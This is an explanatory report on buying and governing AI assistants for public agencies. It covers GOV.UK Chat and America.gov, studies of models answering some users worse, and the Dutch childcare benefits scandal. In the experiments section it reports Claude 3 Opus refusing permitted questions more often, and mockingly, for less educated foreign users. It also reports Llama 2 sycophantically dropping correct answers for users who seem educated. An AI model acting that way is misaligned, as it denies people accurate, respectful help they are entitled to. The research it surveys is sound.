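# Procurement and liability rules for AI assistants used by public agencies

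## How agencies buy AI assistants and what equal quality means

Public agencies in several countries now offer assistants that answer questions about benefits, taxes, visas and health care in ordinary language. The answers come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Governments rarely build these models and usually buy access to them, often through a contractor. The people who use the assistants may have no other quick way to find out what a rule requires of them. Procurement rules govern what an agency must ask of a seller before signing and during the contract, and liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. Both are much older than language models, and agencies now have to apply them to a product whose answers can change with the wording of the question.

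An *information assistant* is a service of this kind that explains rules, entitlements or procedures to the public or to caseworkers, without deciding anyone's case. It can work well on average and still explain them less well to some people than to others, and agencies mostly publish the average.

### How an assistant produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat, the assistant in the British government's phone app, is unusually well documented. DSIT, the UK technology ministry, published a technical record of it in October 2025, when the tool was on trial with at most 2,000 users. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK site, built the assistant around a commercial model and did no training of its own.

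When a user sends a question, a pattern check looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. The language model then sorts the question into a category, which determines the kind of response. For an ordinary question, the system then searches government guidance. GDS has split about 100,000 pages of this guidance into roughly 700,000 passages and converted each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest passages. The model receives the question, those passages and an instruction to ignore its training data and write only from GOV.UK content. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes, with links to the source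 pages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

Retrieval makes an assistant less likely to invent an answer, but the search can still fetch the wrong passage, or the model can drop a condition from the right one. LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. It got mixed results and warned that answers drawn only from official guidance can still be wrong or incomplete. Each step could also work less well for some people's questions than for others. Odd phrasing may pull up the wrong page, and a question in Spanish has to match passages written in English. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

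An assistant's behaviour can change overnight because the instructions and filters sit outside the model. The US government launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information, on 29 September 2026. That day it used official assessments to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election, but a day later it declined to answer the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Nobody outside the government could establish whether officials had changed the settings. A buyer's test results therefore describe the system only as it was on the day of the test.

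### Who is using them

*The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes America.gov at its launch. The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and covers benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It takes spoken questions in English, Spanish and French. For now it only provides information, but the government plans to add applications and renewals in 2027, such as enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

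In two British pilots, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to benefits to visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The tool officially launched in May. The Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports 7,800 users and 15,000 questions since a quiet release in late March, with benefits among the three busiest topics. Those users are a small share of the GOV.UK app's 563,000 registered users, a total reported in Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). In August, the Service still called the tool experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

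The American federal figures are larger but less specific, since they cover every kind of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. The Social Security Administration listed 17 uses in service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its total. In health and medical services, the Department of Health and Human Services listed 89 uses and Veterans Affairs listed 166. Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, listed 86 uses that supported law enforcement. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that uses of generative AI alone, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024 at 11 agencies.

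These inventories probably undercount assistants for staff. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House budget office (OMB), allows an agency to report "searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system" once for all its offices, unless the use is high-impact. A tool that caseworkers consult all day can therefore appear as a single entry. General chatbots are certainly widespread among officials. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a senior budget official as saying that more than three quarters of large agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees.

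### The parties and the stages of a purchase

Several organisations usually stand between the model and the person asking. A *model developer* such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trains the model, and a cloud company may host it. An *integrator* connects it to the agency's documents, writes the instructions and builds the filters. A *reseller* passes on licences and changes little. The *agency* supplies the guidance and decides what the assistant may talk about. The *user* has no contract with any of them. An agency can also do the integration itself, as GDS did for GOV.UK Chat, with engineering advice from Anthropic and hosting by Amazon. In the United States, according to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which agencies disclosed who did the work.

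*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) divides a conventional public purchase into planning, solicitation, review and award, contracting, and use. A California purchase shows the early stages. The state's health and human services agency, CalHHS, wanted people who are not fluent in English to get timely information about public benefits. It published this goal as a problem statement (State of California, *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI*, 2024) and left the technical solution to the bidders. The state's purchasing department then issued a "Request for Innovative Ideas" on the agency's behalf. Accenture, a consulting firm, became a contractor through that process, and CalHHS's *Statement of Work* (2024) commits it to a proof of concept, or trial version. The state tax department, CDTFA, ran a parallel process for its call centre and picked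 two firms to work on the same problem. CDTFA's *Statement of Work* (2024) is the contract document for one of them, SymSoft. In all, six vendors took on contracts to "test, iterate, and evaluate" such trials, according to State of California's *Vendor contracts*.

An agency's initial wording can determine whether sellers must provide equal quality across languages. Starbridge's *Discover opportunities months before the RFP drops* includes a notice showing that the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, asked about multilingual support when it surveyed the market for AI contact centres. A seller can meet a requirement for multilingual support with software that accepts Spanish. If an agency also wants the Spanish answers to be as good as the English ones, it has to write that down as a separate requirement.

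If a trial leads to a full purchase, the system should have to pass an *acceptance test* before the buyer accepts it and pays. Payroll software is fairly simple to test because the right figures are known in advance. Testing an assistant requires a set of questions with agreed ideal answers, a marking scheme and a pass mark. GDS keeps such a set for its own evaluations. If all the questions are in fluent English, the test cannot show whether users who don't write fluent English get worse answers, however many questions it contains.

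The next stage is *renewal*. When Massachusetts sought an assistant for state employees, it proposed an initial term of 24 months, with renewals by mutual agreement and at most six months for implementation, according to HigherGov's *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner*. Two years is a long time for this technology. GDS designed its system so that it could swap in newer models as they appeared, which is sensible engineering, but an agency may then renew something quite different from what it tested. By renewal, the agency also has records of real questions and can still decline to continue.

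Many purchases never pass through these stages. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of seven US cities and found that the cities acquired a good deal of AI in other ways, often because it cost too little to require competitive bids. Interviewees also described vendors who invoked trade secrecy when staff asked basic questions about performance. Some prices have since fallen almost to nothing. GSA (2025) announced an agreement that gives federal agencies xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per organisation for 18 months. Agencies that scrutinise only larger purchases will miss such a product. GSA's USAi platform is a partial remedy because it lets agencies try models from several developers before they buy (Washington Technology, *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*, 2025). But a trial of the model alone leaves out the agency's documents, instructions and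 filters, which may cause a good share of the errors.

### Harm without a decision

A *decision system* is software whose output grants, refuses, flags or reclaims something in an individual case. An information assistant does none of this, and agencies rely on the difference. DSIT wrote in the appeals section of its record that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists any decisions. US federal policy draws a similar line by classing AI uses as high-impact when their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact in 2025. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then ruled them out, often because they judged that the AI was not the "principal basis" of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to judge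 whether AI is the principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether a system plays any part in the decision.

An invented case shows what the line leaves out. A benefit rule requires recipients to report a rise in earnings by the tenth day of the following month and attach their payslips. Ruth, Minh and Elena all earned more in March because they worked longer hours, so they must report by 10 April. Ruth asks the agency's assistant in fluent English when she has to report the change. Minh asks in halting English, "March I work more hour, when I must tell?" Elena asks the same question in Spanish.

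Ruth's answer gives the date and mentions the payslips, but Minh's gives only the date. He sends his report on 8 April, the office returns it as incomplete, and the deadline passes. Elena is told she can report the change at her yearly renewal, so she waits. In the autumn the agency stops her payments and demands money back. In both cases the agency applied its rule correctly. The file shows a late report and probably doesn't mention a chatbot, and an appeal arguing that the deadline hadn't passed would fail.

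Governments do receive questions like Minh's. A reader asked in uncertain English, below the Government Digital Service's launch announcement, whether the photograph for a citizenship application should show the applicant or the referees.

### The quality gap

The *quality gap* is the difference between two groups of users in the rate of correct and complete answers to equivalent questions. If the first group gets such answers to a share p₁ of its questions, and the second group to a share p₂, the gap is p₁ − p₂. Questions are equivalent when the facts and the right answer are the same, as they are for Ruth, Minh and Elena. Without that condition, a group that asks harder questions would seem to get worse service.

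An answer is *accurate* if what it states is true and *complete* if it includes everything the person needs to act. Elena's answer was inaccurate, and Minh's was incomplete. The Government Digital Service combines the two measures. Its assessors mark an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that fail cover only part of the question. On that measure, GOV.UK Chat rose from 76% to 90%. The figure covers all topics together, with no separate result for people who write weak English, so they could be getting worse answers than other users. If four fifths of users got good answers 92.5% of the time and the remaining fifth only 80%, the overall figure would still be 90%.

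*Refusals* should count too, at least where the guidance contains the answer. In its web pilot, GDS noticed that some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. It added clarifying questions, and the assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Leaving refusals out can hide a large gap. Suppose an assistant receives the same 100 questions in English and Spanish. In English it answers 90 and gets 81 right, and in Spanish it answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 90% in both languages, but its accuracy across all 100 questions is 27 percentage points lower in Spanish. Refusals can also vary between users for no visible reason. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that America.gov answered some people's questions about the 2020 election but not others'.

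*Tone* is harder to score, and needs a rating separate from the rate of good answers. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* warns that stiff, bureaucratic wording can alienate people, and recommends plain language and a route to a human being. But plain language can make an answer less complete. A benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles will simplify an answer or translate it into Spanish on request, and shows the original source passages beside its summary, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). That helps a caseworker who can read the source, but Elena, alone with a simplified answer and a link to an English page, could not easily tell that the answer had left out the payslips.

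### Three legal terms

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. American lawyers usually call it disparate treatment. Instructing an AI assistant to give shorter answers to people with foreign names would be a clear example.

In American law, a neutral practice has a *disparate impact* if it harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The British and EU term is indirect discrimination. This concept fits Minh and Elena's situation better because the same software handled everyone's question. A measured quality gap would be evidence for such a claim, but they would also have to connect language to a protected characteristic, typically national origin or ethnicity. The agency could then try to justify the practice.

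*Liability* is legal responsibility for compensating someone for a loss. It generally requires that someone breached a duty under a contract, a statute or the general law of negligence, and that the breach caused the loss. Elena would need a record of the answer and proof that she relied on it. She has no contract with the integrator or the model developer, so she would most likely bring her claim against the agency. Whether the agency can then recover the money from its suppliers depends largely on what it wrote into the contract.

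## Experiments on whether assistants answer some users worse

Ruth, Minh and Elena are invented, but researchers have tested real models on similar cases by keeping a question fixed and changing only who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026), from MIT, is the fullest such experiment. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B, and reported worse answers for people with less schooling, weaker English or a foreign background. Although the paper appeared in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, its models date from 2024, and an agency buying now would get later ones. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current products behave.

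### Biographies in front of exam questions

The researchers used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They placed a short first-person biography before each question and told the model to reply with one of the answer choices. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin, and a control condition had no biography. Accuracy was the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a wrong answer did.

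The preprint, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), includes some of the biographies. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, who plays the violin. Alexei comes from "small village in Russia, not much school there", and likes fishing and old cars. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. To compare countries, the team also adapted real doctoral students' web pages, changing the names and institutions, then made less educated versions.

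On TruthfulQA all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers, and worst for users who were both. On SciQ, GPT-4's losses in the same comparison were too small to distinguish from chance. A further experiment paired biographies that differed in education but had nearly the same wording and hobbies. It gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
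|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's SciQ score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and no lower for the educated Iranian. For the less educated Iranian, it was almost 25 points lower. A test that varied one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of the combined effect.

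Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its SciQ score fell by 12 to 23 points with any biography attached, and it fell almost as much for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. This looks more like the effect of extra text on a small model than like worse treatment of one group. But Llama scored about 90% for educated users and about 75% for less educated ones when the biographies were adapted from doctoral students' pages. Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranians with those biographies, compared with 69% in the table. GPT-4's SciQ score also fell by two to three points for every less educated user, including Americans. The disadvantage for less educated users therefore recurs across biographies, but its size depends heavily on how the biographies are written.

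Refusals were a problem only with Claude. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. Again, neither trait alone raised the rate much. It was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from any group. Claude refused to tell one user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, replying that the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for the other users.

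The researchers also judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to educated users. Even at Claude's highest refusal rate, such refusals would make up roughly one answer in twenty. Some replies imitated broken English, including one that correctly told Alexei the answer was a bar graph.

### How well biographies stand in for users

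Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that people don't usually give a biography before asking a question, but point out that ChatGPT's memory feature stores similar facts about its users. They also acknowledge that models caricature the people they are asked to imitate. GPT-4 wrote some of the biographies when asked for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". Several of Claude's mocking replies open with a stage direction about speaking simply, which suggests that it may have taken the biography as a character to play. A question in halting English, without a biography, might not prompt it to do this.

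The multiple-choice format also limits the findings because it can't record omissions. Minh's answer, for example, gave the right date but left out the payslips. The answer options also help a model work out what a badly phrased question is about. Unlike GOV.UK Chat, the models in the experiments had no official guidance to draw on. The quality gap in a deployed assistant could therefore be larger or smaller than the one MIT measured.

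A follow-up study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested the effect of what users say about themselves separately from the effect of how they write. It asked two small models to complete sentences drawn from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be Black, Singaporean or White, and in others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singapore English. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused or gave evasive replies 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. When only the dialect signalled identity, the difference almost disappeared. This supports the suspicion that explicit biographies exaggerate the problem, although the dialect appeared in just one line of each prompt. Earlier studies reviewed in *Language Models Change Facts Based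 on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models handled African American English worse in tasks such as logical and mathematical reasoning.

Kearney and colleagues came closer to real use by taking 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and placing each one before new questions on medical symptoms, legal rights, US benefits, politics and salaries. Each question was worded identically every time, so only the earlier conversation could change the answer. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. In some subject areas, more than half of the questions received significantly different answers depending on the user's ethnicity or gender.

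Their questions about benefits most closely resemble an agency's work. Each question included all the facts needed to decide whether the user was eligible, and eligibility did not depend on gender. Both models were still less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men.

The researchers measured shifts in the probability of a "yes", and a shift can be statistically significant without changing the answer a user would see. For the medical and legal sets, they chose questions on which the models were most uncertain. They measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show which group got the worse answer. The results also don't isolate the effect of writing style, because some people may have stated their identity in the conversations. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked models the same factual questions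 on behalf of 100 invented people and scored how similar the answers were. Model averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means the same content. This study has a similar limit, because two answers can differ a good deal and both be right.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also cite a field evaluation by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, in which ChatGPT users entered the test questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT generally performed worse when it had personal information about the user. Equally good answers may still help some people more than others, because people use them differently. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) attributes some learners' advantage to how they went about learning. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a randomised trial with trained staff, in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when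 the chatbots were accurate.

### Newer models and other languages

None of these studies repeats the MIT experiment on a leading model from 2026, so they don't show whether a biography like Alexei's still has the same effect. The evidence on languages is much better. On many tests, the gap between languages has shrunk to a few points or less in the best commercial models. It remains large in many models that anyone can download and run, which an agency might prefer for cost or privacy reasons.

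The most careful health study is *HealMed* (2026). Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts helped build a test with 1,000 items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual experts checked every translation. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. They compared scores in six languages with plenty of digital text, such as English, Spanish and Chinese, against scores in three languages with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The five commercial models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the second group, while the three models specialised for medicine scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower.

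Average accuracy can hide large losses in lower-resource languages. Two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had overall accuracies of 65.0% and 65.3%, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma lost 9.7. Results also varied among languages within a group. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points below English in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

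*HealMed* also includes open-ended questions, which resemble what a patient would type. Another language model marked the answers out of five. GPT-5.4 did no worse in the lower-resource languages, scoring 4.35 there and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones. But across the ten models in this part, the share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10.3% in English to 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu, often because of wrong terminology or clumsy language. Outright refusals are now rare. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of these questions, while the older GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu.

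Other health studies found similar gaps. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models and found that nearly all had marked weaknesses in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), four of five models reasoned better about diagnoses in English than in French, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on an 18-point scale. The exception was OpenAI's o3.

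Outside medicine, *KatotohananQA* (2025) translated TruthfulQA, one of the two tests in the MIT study, into Filipino. Accuracy averaged 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino, though GPT-5 did equally well in both. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four leading models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English and found no significant difference. That result does not rule out a gap, because the sample was small. For xAI's Grok 4, the estimated English advantage was 2.5 points, and the margin of error allowed for an advantage as large as 6 points.

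The gap can return on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps instead of just answering. On one measure, Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, scored 51.7 in English and 36.9 in Spanish. The result covers only one model, but it is relevant to the plan to add applications and renewals to America.gov.

Translation can distort all such comparisons. When the *HealMed* team replaced machine translations with expert-corrected versions, scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu rose or fell by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points. These changes are about as large as the whole gap in the best models. An agency that machine-translates its English test questions could therefore report a false gap or miss a real one.

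### Why the answers differ

The most obvious explanation is that models have seen less text in some languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested questions that do not depend on culture and found that every model did better in English than in each of 13 other languages, even French and Chinese. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found that the Llama 3.1 models answered school-level factual questions less well in languages other than English. Common test data are also skewed towards English, which makes the weakness easy to overlook. In a sample of 600 chatbot conversations from a widely used collection, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76% were in English, the language of about 26% of internet users, and one was in Arabic. But the amount of text cannot explain everything, since the models in *HealMed* did about as well in Thai as in Chinese.

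A model may also adjust its answer to what it has inferred about the user. Most experiments can only suggest this, because they change the prompt and the inference together. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* tests it more directly on Llama 2, an old model, using an existing method to read the model's internal estimate of a user's education and push it up or down. The push came after the model had solved an arithmetic problem and the user had insisted on a wrong answer. The model accepted the wrong answer 62% of the time with no push, 97% when pushed towards "educated" and 39% when pushed the other way. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect.

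Here the apparently less educated user ended up with the right answer more often. When the roles were reversed, so that the model was wrong and the user was right, Llama 2 accepted the correction 99.5% of the time from users who seemed educated and 64% of the time from users who seemed uneducated. Minh would find it harder than Ruth to get such an assistant to correct a mistake.

Information about a user might influence an answer without appearing in it. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points rarer in models' final answers than in their written reasoning. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on human ratings is partly why assistants answer some users worse, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what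 they already believe.

The language of a question can also lead a model to assume the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models questions in English and Chinese about matters such as unemployment insurance, tax and health care, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied American rules to 74.5% of the English questions and China's rules to 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven models, including GPT-5.4, showed this pattern. A Chinese speaker in Ohio could therefore receive a fluent and accurate account of a system that does not apply to her. An assistant restricted to one government's guidance should largely avoid this error, but a general chatbot used by a caseworker may not.

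The phrasing of a question affects the quality of the answer even if the model infers nothing about the person. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 downloadable models. The researchers rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, spelling and how fully it developed its ideas. One step up in a single quality raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from 1 to 4 would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with a gain of 0.21 from using a model ten times larger.

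Grammar and vocabulary mattered less than spelling, punctuation and how fully the prompt set out its content. This would make sense if the problem is that requests are unclear, rather than that they sound foreign. All the prompts were for writing tasks and a second model did the scoring, so the figures may not apply to questions about benefits.

*The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (Sapru, 2026) tested benefits questions, but only the search step that comes before the answer. Sapru wrote 25 questions twice, once in official terms and once in everyday ones, such as "can I still get food stamps if I work part time". Both versions of each question had the same correct passage among 51 federal eligibility rules. A standard keyword search put that passage in its top five results for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. The official versions shared 63% of their main terms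 with the correct passage, while the everyday versions shared 11%.

A simple list of equivalents, which replaced "food stamps" with the programme's official name, raised the 11 to 20. Sapru wrote both the list and the questions, so a real agency should expect a smaller improvement. All three search methods he tried relied on matching words. The embeddings in GOV.UK Chat are meant to match meanings and may well do better, but he did not test them. Fluent native speakers also say "food stamps", so this problem affects many users besides people like Minh.

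Finally, assistants may answer some users worse because the source documents for those users are worse. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that, out of six regional news services, several chatbots were least accurate on the Hindi one. GPT-5 answered 75.4% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 85.0% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 90.0% correctly, compared with 95.6% overall. Thinner or less accessible Hindi sources could explain this, but so could the models' weaker Hindi.

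Immigration guidance also goes out of date. *ImmigrationQA* (2026), a set of questions on US immigration law, marks 47.6% of its training examples as likely to become wrong after a policy change. If an agency updates its English pages first and the Spanish ones months later, Elena could get an outdated answer even if the model's Spanish is perfect. Testers could help locate the fault by giving the model the correct, current passage by hand. If Elena's answer then matched Ruth's, the problem would be in the documents or the search, and a better model might not fix it.

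## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Over about six years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The authority used a decision system to select claims for inspection, but the same discrimination law applies to information assistants. The case also shows how much compensation can cost once a public body has lost track of whom it harmed. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system for welfare applications, but dropped it after seeing how it performed on live cases.

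### How a risk score became a demand for repayment

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, before checking most claims, and settles the final amount after the year ends. The most detailed account of how the authority chose which claims to check is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report completed in July 2020 by the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

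From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month the model compared claims with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and nursery, and gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. Staff manually checked the 100 claims with the highest scores. The tax authority also told the regulator that staff checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8. Staff could not see which indicators had produced a score.

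One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while a German registered in Utrecht counted as non-Dutch, although both could be entitled to the benefit. Being non-Dutch raised an applicant's score but could not make it high on its own. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

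A high score could delay payment and usually led to a request for documents. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. But parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

The tax authority then applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had received €10,000 could owe all of it if she could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019. The tax authority also refused payment plans to parents it had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

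### What it has cost

The whole government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That November the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The tax authority had unlawfully kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, used nationality in its risk model and used it in searches for organised fraud. The minister admitted all three violations. In April 2022 the regulator announced another fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and like the first it only moved money from one part of the state to another.

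Compensation is costing far more. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 interview with the minister in charge. About 70,000 people have come forward, and the government has recognised 44,000 of them as victims. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, which adds up to about €1.3 billion. Most of the budget therefore goes on other things, such as further damages, debts and support from municipalities.

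The government hopes to finish the financial part by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date, and that each extra year would cost about €200 million. A bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

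Nobody knows how many families the tax authority wronged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. But according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in assessing claims told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, at most 24,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents were victims. The ministry replied that it could not tell without reassessing every file, and it does not plan to reclaim the money. NRC also found that the mistaken payments had delayed help for the real victims.

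### The model's share of the harm

The risk model probably selected only some of these families. At 100 claims a month, it would have picked at most about 9,000 between 2013 and July 2020, when managers shut it down. The number could be higher if staff did check every claim scoring above 0.8.

Officials also ran their own searches for organised fraud, which brought other families under suspicion. These searches mostly targeted childcare agencies, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officials saw a possible sign of fraud when an agency's customers had similar nationalities. In January 2014 officials pulled the records of every Ghanaian who had applied for the benefit since the start of 2013. They wrote in their summary that they had found no link between nationality and abuse.

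The model made non-Dutch parents more likely to be checked, but strict law and official practice made the check ruinous. If the tax authority had explained what was missing and reclaimed only the disputed amount, a wrongly flagged parent would have faced a delay and some paperwork. Choosing claims at random while keeping the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, but of every background. BTW Media reports that a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 likewise blamed politicians, legislators, officials and courts.

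Human review gave little protection because the reviewers did not know why a case had been selected. In 2020 the regulator concluded that the model did not make automated decisions, which data protection law restricts, because an employee assessed each selected claim. But in 2024 the state's lawyers advised that automated risk selection could well count as automated decision-making. An agency that describes its software as merely advisory may therefore still be subject to those restrictions.

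Poor records also made the scandal harder to investigate. In 2017 the tax authority assured the regulator in writing that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select claimants by nationality. The director withdrew that assurance in 2019. By then an employee had deleted the nationality searches, and the tax authority had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016.

### Nationality, language and European law

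The EU's main law in this area is the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which member states implement through their own statutes. It prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in social protection, including social security and health care, and in services offered to the public. It applies to public bodies as well as companies, whether or not a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, unless the defendant can show that the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

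The directive also shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. A measured quality gap in an assistant's answers could be such a fact. An agency that had never tested for a gap would have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

However, the directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. An indicator that separates Dutch from non-Dutch applicants therefore falls outside it at first sight, and language is not a protected ground either. Both can still lead to indirect ethnic discrimination, because a rule about nationality or language may fall mainly on people of one ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice has taken different approaches to such proxies:

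- In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, although the company's practice referred to a district.
- In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court found no ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin.
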